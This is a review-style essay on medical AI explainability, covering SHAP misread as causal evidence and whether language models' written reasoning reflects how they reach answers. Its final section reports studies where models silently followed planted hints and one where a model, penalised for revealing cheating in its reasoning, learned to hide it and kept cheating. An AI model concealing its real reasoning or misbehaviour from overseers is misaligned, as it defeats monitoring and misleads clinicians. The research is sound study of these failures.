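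A specific statement about causes would have to be about the patient. Shown next to the invented heart attack score, it could explain why the score treats a statin as a sign of risk, then add that stopping the drug would put the patient in more danger. The Navigator also describes a limit and then answers the question, but here the answer has to come from trials or medical knowledge, because no further explanation of the model could supply it. For an unfamiliar protein, there may be no answer to give, and then the statement could only describe the limit. In the Navigator study, a description of the limits helped people, but those who got only that description still missed over half of the unanswerable questions. Neither Xuan and colleagues nor Tešić and Hahn tested a statement about causes in the world.

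A causal diagram could make the same point visually, such as with an arrow from sepsis to blood pressure. *Belief Miner* (2024) reports two related studies in which 94 and 101 online workers built causal diagrams of climate change. The researchers compared these with causal relations supplied by climate scientists. Many workers overestimated the impact of certain factors, and those with flawed diagrams were less confident in them. The researchers interpret the lower confidence as a sign that the method counters false causal beliefs. But people can doubt a diagram without correcting it, and the studies didn't involve explanations of AI systems.

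Building a diagram could still reveal what a clinician believes after reading an explanation. Showing the clinician a finished diagram would supply the direction of causation that a SHAP chart lacks, but someone would have to know that direction first.

Wan and colleagues want organizations to train staff in how an algorithm works in general and where it falls short, and to explicitly discourage them from treating explanations as descriptions of real causal processes. They also suggest showing staff many cases together with the actual outcomes, to improve the beliefs they bring to an explanation. Seeing such cases could improve their predictions, but it wouldn't reliably teach them about causes. A doctor who reviewed the records of pneumonia patients with asthma would see that few of them died and could learn the same dangerous rule as the model.

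They did not test any of these suggestions. The best evidence that training helps comes from the Navigator study. Participants took the final test without the chatbot and on applicants they hadn't seen, so they must have learned something general about what the explanations could show. But the study took about 14 minutes, so it can't show whether a clinician would remember the lesson on the next shift.

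## How explanations affect diagnosis, treatment and advice

The harm from misreading an explanation depends on the decision that follows. A clinician can question a suspicious risk score or diagnose a disease without knowing what causes the disease, but to choose a treatment, the clinician must know something about what will change the patient's condition.

### What each decision requires

A clinician deciding whether to trust a model's output needs a claim about the model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. A visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Knowing this is useful even though it doesn't explain why patients die. Priests often come because staff or relatives already expect a death, so the predictions may only reflect their judgment and could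 go wrong if visiting habits changed.

A reliable sign of a disease may be enough to diagnose it, even if it doesn't cause the disease. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, so doctors use high troponin to diagnose heart attacks. A doctor who saw troponin at the top of a model's SHAP chart could reasonably be reassured about the model.

Choosing a treatment, unlike making a diagnosis, requires knowing what an intervention would do. Removing troponin from the patient's blood would not help, while reopening the blocked artery can save heart muscle. Doctors know this from trials and physiology, and could not have learned it from an explanation of a diagnostic model. Advice requires the same kind of knowledge. Telling the patient to lose weight to avoid another heart attack is good advice only if losing weight lowers the risk.

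Many decisions involve both diagnosis and treatment. When a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics, the score and its explanation bear on whether the patient has sepsis, while the evidence that antibiotics work comes from elsewhere. Problems arise when doctors also use the explanation to choose a treatment. Abgrall and colleagues come close to recommending this. They praise an early-warning system that identifies the factors behind each patient's prediction, because doctors can then respond better by "focusing on modifiable factors". But changing a factor that drives the prediction may not help the patient, even if the factor is easy to change. In the invented sepsis ward, a doctor could reduce the score of a patient with low blood pressure by prescribing tablets that lower the patient's blood pressure further.

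### Experiments with clinicians

Explanations may not help much even with the first kind of decision, recognising a bad output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

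Each clinician first judged two cases unaided, and together they were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six more with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one that the team had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model. Compared with the unaided cases, the predictions changed their accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

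| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the ordinary model improved it, and heatmaps made little difference to either effect. With a biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did about two points better than those who didn't, but the margin of error ran from roughly three points worse to seven points better. DeGrave and colleagues could edit the images to check what similar maps suggested, but a clinician looking at one patient's heatmap has to decide without that check.

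Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to pick antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Machine-learning recommendations did not bring their choices closer to those of an expert panel. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation, clinicians made worse choices than they did with no recommendation.

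In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI system's suggestion changed the doses they prescribed, but adding a simple explanation had no further effect. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. A survey asking clinicians whether they find explanations useful is therefore poor evidence of how much explanations influence them.

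Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025) did find an effect in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*. They asked 63 surgeons and physicians to make decisions in six written cases before and after seeing a system's advice, and they measured

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision).

If a doctor first orders two units of blood, the system advises four, and the doctor settles on three, the doctor has moved halfway toward the advice, so the weight of the advice is 0.5. The average weight was 0.50 when clinicians saw only the system's result, 0.61 when they also saw a SHAP chart, and 0.73 when they saw the chart with an explanation in clinical language.

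These numbers measure how far the clinicians moved towards the advice, not whether they should have, since following bad advice more closely does more harm. The clinical wording is also the version most likely to be read as a claim about causes, because it presents a list of features as an account of the patient.

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published experiment with clinicians, measured what clinicians believed about the causes of a disease. Prescriptions are the closest measure, but a doctor may change a dose because they trust the system, not because they believe something new about what the drug does. So the claim that explanations mislead doctors about disease still rests on experiments with the general public and on what researchers write.

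Researchers could test clinicians with versions of the two ratings that Tešić and Hahn used for office plants and salaries. They could show some of the clinicians an explanation of the kidney model, then ask all of them how common kidney disease is among patients on insulin and whether stopping the insulin would protect the kidneys. If those who saw the explanation were more likely to think that stopping insulin would help, but gave similar estimates of how common the disease is, the explanation would have changed their causal beliefs without changing their predictive ones.

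### How published studies word their explanations

Most doctors will read a model's explanation in a journal article before they see one on a ward, and the article's wording may suggest how to interpret it. Ramspek and colleagues found causal interpretations in 30% of the prediction studies they reviewed. In a larger audit of health research in general, *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022) rated a sample of 1,170 articles from 18 leading journals. In 44.5% of the articles, the recommendations implied a stronger causal claim than the description of the results did, often because researchers wrote that two things were "associated" and then advised readers as if one caused the other.

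No comparable audit of medical studies that use SHAP seems to exist, so individual papers can show how the wording goes wrong but not how often this happens.

In *Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment*, Türkegün Şengül and Nemutlu Samur (2026) trained models on spinal-fluid measurements from 333 older adults, 91 of whom had very mild or mild dementia. They write in their methods section that a negative SHAP value indicates a "risk-reducing (protective) effect". One measurement was amyloid-β42, the protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its level in spinal fluid tends to fall as it collects in the brain, so high readings gave negative SHAP values, and the protein would count as protective by the paper's definition.

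The results section is more careful and mostly describes features as "associated with" impairment. But the discussion also suggests that cystatin C, the second most influential feature, may have ranked highly because it stops amyloid from clumping. The ranking can't support the claim that cystatin C protects the brain, though the claim may be true. Average cystatin C levels did not clearly differ between people with and without impairment (p = 0.061), so its rank depends largely on what it adds to the other measurements. The limitations section discusses the small sample and the single research centre but not causation.

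Three other papers from 2026 do warn against causal readings, but some are more consistent with that warning than others. In *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, Abegaz and Frietze (2026) studied people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. They state several times that SHAP values are not evidence of causation. But their conclusion calls body measurements "central determinants" of weight improvement, and diabetes duration, baseline blood sugar and other treatments "key drivers" of blood sugar control.

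The finding about body measurements has a simpler explanation, which is that a low starting BMI predicts success largely because of how the study defined success. It counted people as improved if their BMI was below 30 about six months after starting the drug. Someone 1.70 metres tall with a BMI of 31 has to lose about 3 kg to get there, while someone of the same height with a BMI of 40 has to lose about 29 kg. The eligibility criteria listed in the paper also don't require a starting BMI of 30 or more, so a person who began at 29 could count as improved without losing any weight.

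Abegaz and Frietze recognised this problem and ran two checks. Removing baseline BMI from the features reduced the AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.90, but they don't mention removing baseline weight, which carries much of the same information. Redefining success as losing at least 5% of body weight reduced the AUROC to 0.72. Abegaz and Frietze still suggest that people with a lower BMI may respond better because of less insulin resistance and inflammation, even though they cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which heavier people lost more weight.

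Abegaz and Frietze also go beyond the disclaimer when they say such models may help identify the patients "most likely to benefit" from the drugs. Everyone in the study took one, so the data can't show what would have happened without it. Suppose one patient has a 70% chance of a good outcome with the drug and 60% without it, while another has a 25% chance with it and 5% without it. The model would rank the first patient higher, but the drug improves the second patient's chance by twice as many percentage points. Abegaz and Frietze call these uses exploratory and want the models tested on other patients first. If those patients all took the drug too, the test would not solve this problem. Solving it requires a model that estimates risk with and without treatment.

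Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, follow their own disclaimer about causality much more closely. They predicted live births from data on 7,773 fertility treatment cycles, and the woman's age and embryo quality had the largest average SHAP values (0.494 and 0.451). In a section called "Interpretability versus causality", they warn that these values don't show that changing a feature would change the chance of a birth. They recommend using the explanations to counsel patients and decide which data to collect, and neither use requires a causal claim.

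The disclaimer gives age and embryo quality as its examples, but nobody can change a patient's age. Misreading the third feature, whether the clinic transferred a fresh or a frozen embryo (0.329), would matter more because clinics can often choose between the two. Fu and colleagues don't recommend either on the basis of the model, but a clinic might do so after reading the chart, so a warning about that feature would be more useful than one about age.

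Dai, Li and Xiao (2026), in *Antibiotic-associated adverse events in bone and joint infections*, used their model even more cautiously. They trained it on side-effect reports sent to the FDA, and its features included facts about the reports, such as the year and who submitted them. They separated these from features of the patient and the drugs so that readers could tell a pattern in reporting from a possible effect of treatment. They used the model only to describe associations and presented their findings as hypotheses to test.

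### Whether clinicians need explanations

If explanations invite false stories about disease and don't reliably expose bad outputs, hospitals might do better without them. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) describes the Validation View, which holds that clinicians can use a system's output without an explanation once the system has passed the tests expected of drugs and medical devices. Holm defends the opposing Explanation View, which holds that clinicians must also be able to understand why the system produced the output.

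People who favour validation often compare AI systems to drugs such as aspirin, which doctors used successfully before anyone knew how it worked. Whether the comparison holds depends on what kind of test the system has passed. A randomised trial shows what happens when doctors give patients a drug, whereas a test of a model's accuracy shows only that its predictions match what happens under existing care, as the asthma rule's did. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors don't. The critics of explanation tools whom Holm quotes do ask for evidence that patients fare better, so their position is stronger than the claim that accuracy is enough.

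Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that the comparison between models and drugs is also weak because a drug's trial results carry over to new hospitals more dependably than a model's accuracy does. A model can fail when a hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats different kinds of patients. Doctors therefore need to know when to override the model, which Grote argues is hard if they can't tell whether it relies on medically sensible features.

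Experiments can test whether an explanation helps doctors decide when to override a model. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. If an explanation leads doctors to correct five of the ten errors and wrongly reject two good outputs, they are right in 93 cases. If they correct two errors and reject five good outputs, they are right in 87. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that heatmaps do little to help doctors separate good outputs from bad ones. Abgrall and colleagues say that clinicians seem worse at catching major errors when a model comes with explanations, possibly because of information overload, but they give no figures. The antidepressant experiment gives some support to their claim.

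Grote prefers models designed to be understandable to explanations added afterwards. One example is a neural network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists compare a scan with earlier cases. Such a design could make the model's output easier to override, but even a fully understandable model can give weight to features that have no effect on the disease.

Holm's main argument is about shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient consider the evidence together and weigh it against what the patient values. In an example borrowed from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Holm argues that she and her doctor can't properly share the decision if the doctor can only tell her that the system is very accurate.

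Holm is right that she deserves more than this, but the explanation that the Explanation View requires may not supply it. A SHAP chart might show that her age and a gene variant raised the score for this operation. She presumably wants to know how much longer she is likely to live if surgeons remove both breasts instead of one, and how certain that estimate is. Answering her requires evidence about the effect of the surgery, which comes from trials and studies of women like her. A system with no explanation tool could help her more than one with a SHAP chart if its developers had used sound evidence to estimate her prospects under each treatment.

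Grote also doubts that patients need explanations of individual outputs. Interpreting charts and statistical summaries would burden them, so Grote would rather they learn how the system works in general from the doctor or a consent form. Holm and Grote agree that someone has to judge how the output applies to the individual patient. Holm adds that no prediction can settle the choice of treatment by itself, because a patient may reject the treatment with the best odds if it would end an activity they love.

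Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, try to resolve the dispute by separating the needs of current and future patients. They argue that accuracy is usually enough to justify a decision about a current patient, and that scientific understanding of causes mainly helps future patients, by improving the knowledge their care depends on. They don't expect machine learning to provide that understanding from large datasets alone, because clinical data are almost never complete enough.

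This division works for aspirin, but it combines two kinds of causal knowledge, knowing that a treatment works and knowing why. Knowing why can wait for future patients, but doctors need to know that a treatment works to treat current ones. If a hospital sends someone with asthma and pneumonia home because an accurate model predicts a low risk, the decision harms that patient. The doctor needs to know that intensive care prevents deaths among such patients, even without knowing how it does so.

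Pierce and colleagues also point out that a doctor may not know what a model's output means, even if the model is accurate and has an explanation tool. A review they cite found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in models built to predict it. Most of the models were described as following one widely accepted definition, but many left out its criterion for urine output. Even models using the same definition could differ on whether "patient weight" meant a measured, estimated or ideal weight. A doctor can't decide what to do about a predicted kidney injury without knowing which condition the model predicts.

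CHAI Hub takes the most optimistic view of clinicians. It accepts that explanations can lead to false causal inferences, but thinks clinicians are used to subtle distinctions and can judge how useful explanations are once they understand this danger. Clinicians also remain legally responsible for decisions based on a model's output, so they have reason to want a way to question it.

Some evidence supports this. The clinicians in the ImmunoScore study interpreted SHAP values correctly, and members of the public learned some of the limits of an explanation in a short session. But people who learn the distinction may not always keep to it. Abegaz and Frietze clearly understood it and still wrote of "key drivers", even though they had time to revise their wording, which a doctor on a busy ward would not have.

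### Reporting guidance and law

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for reporting studies of medical prediction models, and PROBAST+AI is a companion tool for judging the risk of bias. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, read TRIPOD+AI as requiring transparent explanation, but say that both documents focus mainly on complete reporting of methods and on bias. They propose additional checks, including recalculating the SHAP values on 1,000 resampled versions of the data to see whether the ranking of features stays stable. They also propose a "causal plausibility assessment", which means checking whether the most influential features fit established medical knowledge, ideally with the help of a causal graph.

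Zhang and colleagues offer the causal check as an addition to the existing guidance, so researchers could presumably follow that guidance and still describe a negative SHAP value as protective. Fu and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, but their section on causality seems to have been their own choice. Zhang and colleagues do state that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects and that researchers need other methods to study causes.

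Their plausibility check could still blur the distinction. Their example is a model that predicts *E. coli* infections in intensive care, with sepsis among its leading features. Sepsis easily passes a check against medical knowledge because it often accompanies infection, but it may be a consequence of the infection being predicted. Drawing a causal graph would make researchers state whether sepsis leads to the infection or results from it. If it results from the infection, they can keep the feature but should report it as a sign of infection.

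The EU's AI Act classes many AI medical devices as high-risk. Once Article 13 applies to these devices, they will have to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Abgrall and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify a level of explainability or require explanation tools, and that developers can meet the requirement through documentation. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. Such an explanation is a claim about the system. Neither article distinguishes what influenced an output from what affects a patient's health, but a developer could argue that using an output appropriately includes not treating its explanation as a list of causes.

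A model's documentation would be a practical place to draw the distinction. Abgrall and colleagues list ten things clinicians should know about a model, including its main features and their "medical relevance". For each feature, a developer could state whether it is a known cause of the disease, a sign of it, a treatment, or something whose role is still unknown.

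## Whether a language model's written reasons show what produced its answer

Readers may mistake a SHAP chart, which describes a model, for a description of a disease. With a language model, a program that responds to text by producing more text, they can make the opposite mistake and read a statement about a disease as a description of the model. For example, a doctor who asks a language model why it suggests a heart attack may read that "the raised troponin indicates heart damage". This is a well-supported statement about the patient. The doctor may also take it as an account of how the model reached its answer, but the model may have reached it in another way.

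Jacovi and colleagues distinguish explaining why an AI system produced an output from justifying the output as correct. A paragraph of medical reasoning appears to do both. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a study in which people, including computer science students, attributed a human-like mind to AI systems more strongly when the systems' explanations were in ordinary language.

### One patient, four possibilities

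Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to hospital with chest pain. His record includes a raised troponin, a note that pressing on his chest makes the pain worse, and a nurse's comment, "probably a heart attack". Given this record, a language model suggests a heart attack and writes a reason for its answer. Whether that reason is medically correct is a separate question from whether it led to the answer.

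| Written reason | The model relied on this reason | The model relied on the nurse's comment |
|---|---|---|
| True: "Raised troponin indicates heart damage" | The reason supports the diagnosis, and the model will probably respond to troponin in similar patients | The reason supports the diagnosis, but the model might have suggested a heart attack with a normal troponin too |
| False: "Pain on pressing the chest points to a heart attack" | The reason doesn't support the diagnosis, and it exposes a fault that could affect other patients | The reason doesn't support the diagnosis, and it doesn't reveal what the model relied on |

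A doctor can tell the rows apart using medical knowledge. A high troponin level is good evidence of heart damage, but other conditions can cause it too, so the doctor would also look at the heart tracing. Tenderness makes a heart attack less likely, but the man may still be having one.

The sentence is the same in both columns, so the text doesn't distinguish them. The difference would matter for the next patient, who has a raised troponin and a nurse's comment that reads "probably indigestion". A model that relies on troponin would probably still suggest a heart attack, while one that relies on the comment might miss it. If the model does rely on tenderness, its developers can look for patients with bruised ribs whom it has misdiagnosed. If it relies on the comment, correcting what it writes about tenderness won't fix its diagnoses.

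### Changing a cue and checking the reasons

To find out which column applies, someone has to change the record and run the model again, for example by deleting only the nurse's comment. If the model no longer suggests a heart attack, the comment influenced its answer. If the original reasons didn't mention the comment, they left out something that helped produce the answer. Researchers often do this in reverse, adding a cue to a question and checking whether the reasons mention it.

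*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation: each written step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must include every critical influence, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition depends on whether the reasons are true, so a model that relied on chest tenderness and said so would fail it, even though its text correctly described how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly.

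In an early experiment from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose the option in that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasons, the models justified the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

Newer "reasoning models" are trained to write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models questions that included hints about the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another study from that year found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training. Reasoning training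 therefore seems to make models more likely to acknowledge hints, though the rates also depend on which hints are used.

### Hints in medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran this kind of test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", and the hint was sometimes wrong.

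| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

A program searched the explanations for references to the hint, so it may have missed subtle ones. Even so, the gap between how often the models followed the hint and how often they mentioned it is too large to dismiss. Claude mentioned the hint more often than the other models, but its answers were no safer, because it followed wrong hints about as often as they did.

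A line that states the answer is cruder than anything in a normal patient record, and a model may treat it as an instruction. The study didn't test the closest equivalent on a ward, a colleague's suggested diagnosis like the nurse's comment. Afolabi and colleagues also tried to make the models favour position B, with almost no effect. The weakness Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 may therefore not apply to these newer models, or at least not to questions this easy for them.

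An earlier medical benchmark, MedOmni-45° (2025), used seven kinds of hint. According to Afolabi and colleagues, no model was at once highly accurate, resistant to misleading hints, and open about them.

### Removing the evidence that a model cites

Other tests start from the model's written reasons. If a model cites the troponin result, researchers can delete that result from the question and see whether the answer changes.

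Afolabi and colleagues asked models for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, and blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. All three models became slightly less accurate when evidence was missing. Afolabi and colleagues report that removals helped more often than they harmed, but they compare the percentage of wrong answers corrected with the percentage of right answers spoiled, and these groups differ greatly in size. If a model gets 92 questions right and 8 wrong, spoiling 4% of the right answers loses about four, while correcting 32% of the wrong ones gains fewer than three.

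Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a similar method with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and the medical model MedGemma, on 150 exam questions. Removing a concept that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. In one question, GPT-4o-mini correctly linked a newborn's small jaw, cleft palate and heart defect to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition. Its answer changed when the team removed the heart defect but not when they removed the facial features, so they classed its mention of those features as a rationalisation.

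A reasoning step can influence an answer even if removing that step leaves the answer unchanged. A patient with typical chest pain, an abnormal heart tracing and a raised troponin would still seem to be having a heart attack if any one of these were missing. A test that removed them one at a time would therefore class all three as irrelevant, although a good doctor would rely on all of them. The same problem arises with the two arsonists, where removing one match doesn't save the forest. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps misses such combinations and gives only a lower bound on their influence.

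The same problem affects Bolla and colleagues' most striking result. Removing a concept changed the answer for 21.2% of the concepts cited for correct answers and 39.8% of those cited for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. But correct answers may have more evidence behind them, and an unsure model may switch answers after almost any edit. Removals changed answers less often when a model gave the same answer each time it was asked, which supports this alternative explanation.

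Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, while the lists of concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. The warning is sensible, but the low overlap is weak evidence for it, because a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when the team asked it the same question repeatedly. Much of the difference between models may therefore be wording.

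### Editing a clinical detail

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They changed details that could matter clinically, such as a patient's age or whether a symptom was present, and checked the new answer and reasoning text. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

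The results below are for the 11 models with available reasoning texts. The paper gives three of the rates, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Text did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% that Xu and colleagues emphasise isn't a rate of unfaithfulness. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models usually had no need to change it. A doctor might also leave out a detail that made no difference. The mountain sickness text is still worrying because it answered a question that wasn't asked.

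The 16.6% is better evidence of unfaithful reasons because in these cases the edit changed the answer and the text didn't mention it, as with an unacknowledged hint. The rate was 35.8% for one small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

Xu and colleagues also altered the reasoning texts, for instance by deleting a step or changing a key word, and had the models continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. The question was still available, so a model could have worked out the answer again without using the altered text. Nine of the models were also tested without writing any reasoning first, and the typical model did about as well, which suggests the text was mostly unnecessary for these questions.

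Xu and colleagues call such a text "decorative" and distinguish this from unfaithful. A decorative text doesn't produce the answer, but it can still be medically accurate and help a doctor check the answer.

All of these medical tests used multiple-choice questions, and most of the models Xu and colleagues tested were small. Nobody seems to have run such tests on the long, untidy notes that hospitals keep. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field.

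### Whether people can follow a reasoning text

Even if a reasoning text helps produce the answer, readers may misjudge how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this with 80 people in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, having preregistered their design and analysis. They took reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school mathematics problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence to see which removals changed its meaning.

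Participants then answered 50 questions. Each showed a later sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the one earlier sentence whose removal had changed the later one. They also saw how the changed sentence began. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. The most popular choice was right on only 40% of the questions. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than with Qwen's (20.9%). Taking longer over a question didn't help.

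One problem, in which James runs 60-metre sprints, shows what these scores measure. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence that gave this distance made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the original problem. A reader would naturally choose that sentence, but the one that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model went on to discuss what it should find first instead.

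That removal changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its final answer. So Levy and colleagues show that people can't tell which sentences shape the next part of a text. Their result doesn't settle whether people also misjudge which facts determined the answer, a question that matters more to a doctor.

### When the written reasoning does carry the computation

Suppose a model works out a drug dose by writing that 70 kg at 15 mg per kg comes to 1,050 mg, and then divides this into three doses of 350 mg. If someone changes the 1,050 to 1,500 and the model continues with doses of 500 mg, it is using the written figure to calculate the doses. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that models often use their written steps this way on difficult tasks because they need the intermediate results. If so, exam questions that models can answer directly would be a poor place to look for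 faithful reasoning. But they also describe models that wrote down a wrong intermediate result and then used the right one without comment, so a written calculation doesn't prove that the model used the figures in it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasons with incomplete ones. They measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning text. Write x for the question, x′ for the question with a hint, c for the text the model writes without the hint, c′ for the text it writes with it, and p for the probability of the hinted answer. They compare

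- the direct effect: p(x′, c) − p(x, c)
- the effect through the text: p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

averaged over many questions. In the chest pain case, suppose the model gives a heart attack a probability of 40% without the nurse's comment. Adding the comment but keeping the old reasoning text raises this to 55%. Removing the comment but using the text that the model wrote with it gives 60%. The comment then has a direct effect of 15 percentage points and an effect of 20 points through the text, even if the text never mentions the nurse.

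When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found that it affected answers through the text in all three of the small models in their main experiments, and in larger models in several settings. In another test, they replaced texts that didn't mention the hint with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the texts influenced some answers even without mentioning the hint. The questions weren't medical, though, and the program that judged whether a text mentioned the hint made many mistakes.

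The researchers also had the models answer the same question repeatedly. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model often leaves the hint out for brevity. Repetition barely raised the small models' chance of mentioning hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

This evidence refutes the claim that written reasons are always invented after the fact. It is less reassuring for a doctor, who usually reads one answer, not 16. In the chest pain example, more than half of the comment's influence passes through the text, but the text discusses only troponin, so a doctor reading it would not learn that the comment mattered.

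### Using a written medical argument

Barez and colleagues used 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how often researchers rely on written reasoning as an explanation of a model. Of the 35 papers about medical AI, 14 made claims that depend on the reasoning text reflecting the model's computation.

A doctor doesn't need that assumption to use the text as a medical argument. If the text gives raised troponin as a sign of heart damage, the doctor can check the laboratory result and the medical evidence, as they would with a student's suggestion. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook knowledge. The justification can still help the doctor verify the diagnosis, but it may hide an error that will appear in other cases.

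The same check works for claims about treatment. If a model writes that stopping a patient's insulin will protect the kidneys, it has made an explicit claim about causes in the world, and the doctor should judge that claim by trials and physiology. A hint test could show what led the model to write the sentence, but not whether it is true.

Finding out whether the model used a shortcut requires changing the input. A hospital could remove colleagues' suggested diagnoses from a set of records, or replace abnormal results with normal ones, and compare the answers. It would have to repeat each run, because language models can give different answers to the same question. A good result would rule out only the shortcuts the hospital tested.

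Training a model to write better explanations may not ensure that they show what produced its answers. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed cheating. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and went on cheating. Rewarding a medical model for explanations that doctors like could similarly improve their medical content without making them more accurate about how the model reached its answers.

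Patients who consult a language model at home often can't check its medical advice either. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten laypeople rate three models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. The doctors saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The groups were small, but the laypeople had only the replies to go on, and all of them were well written.
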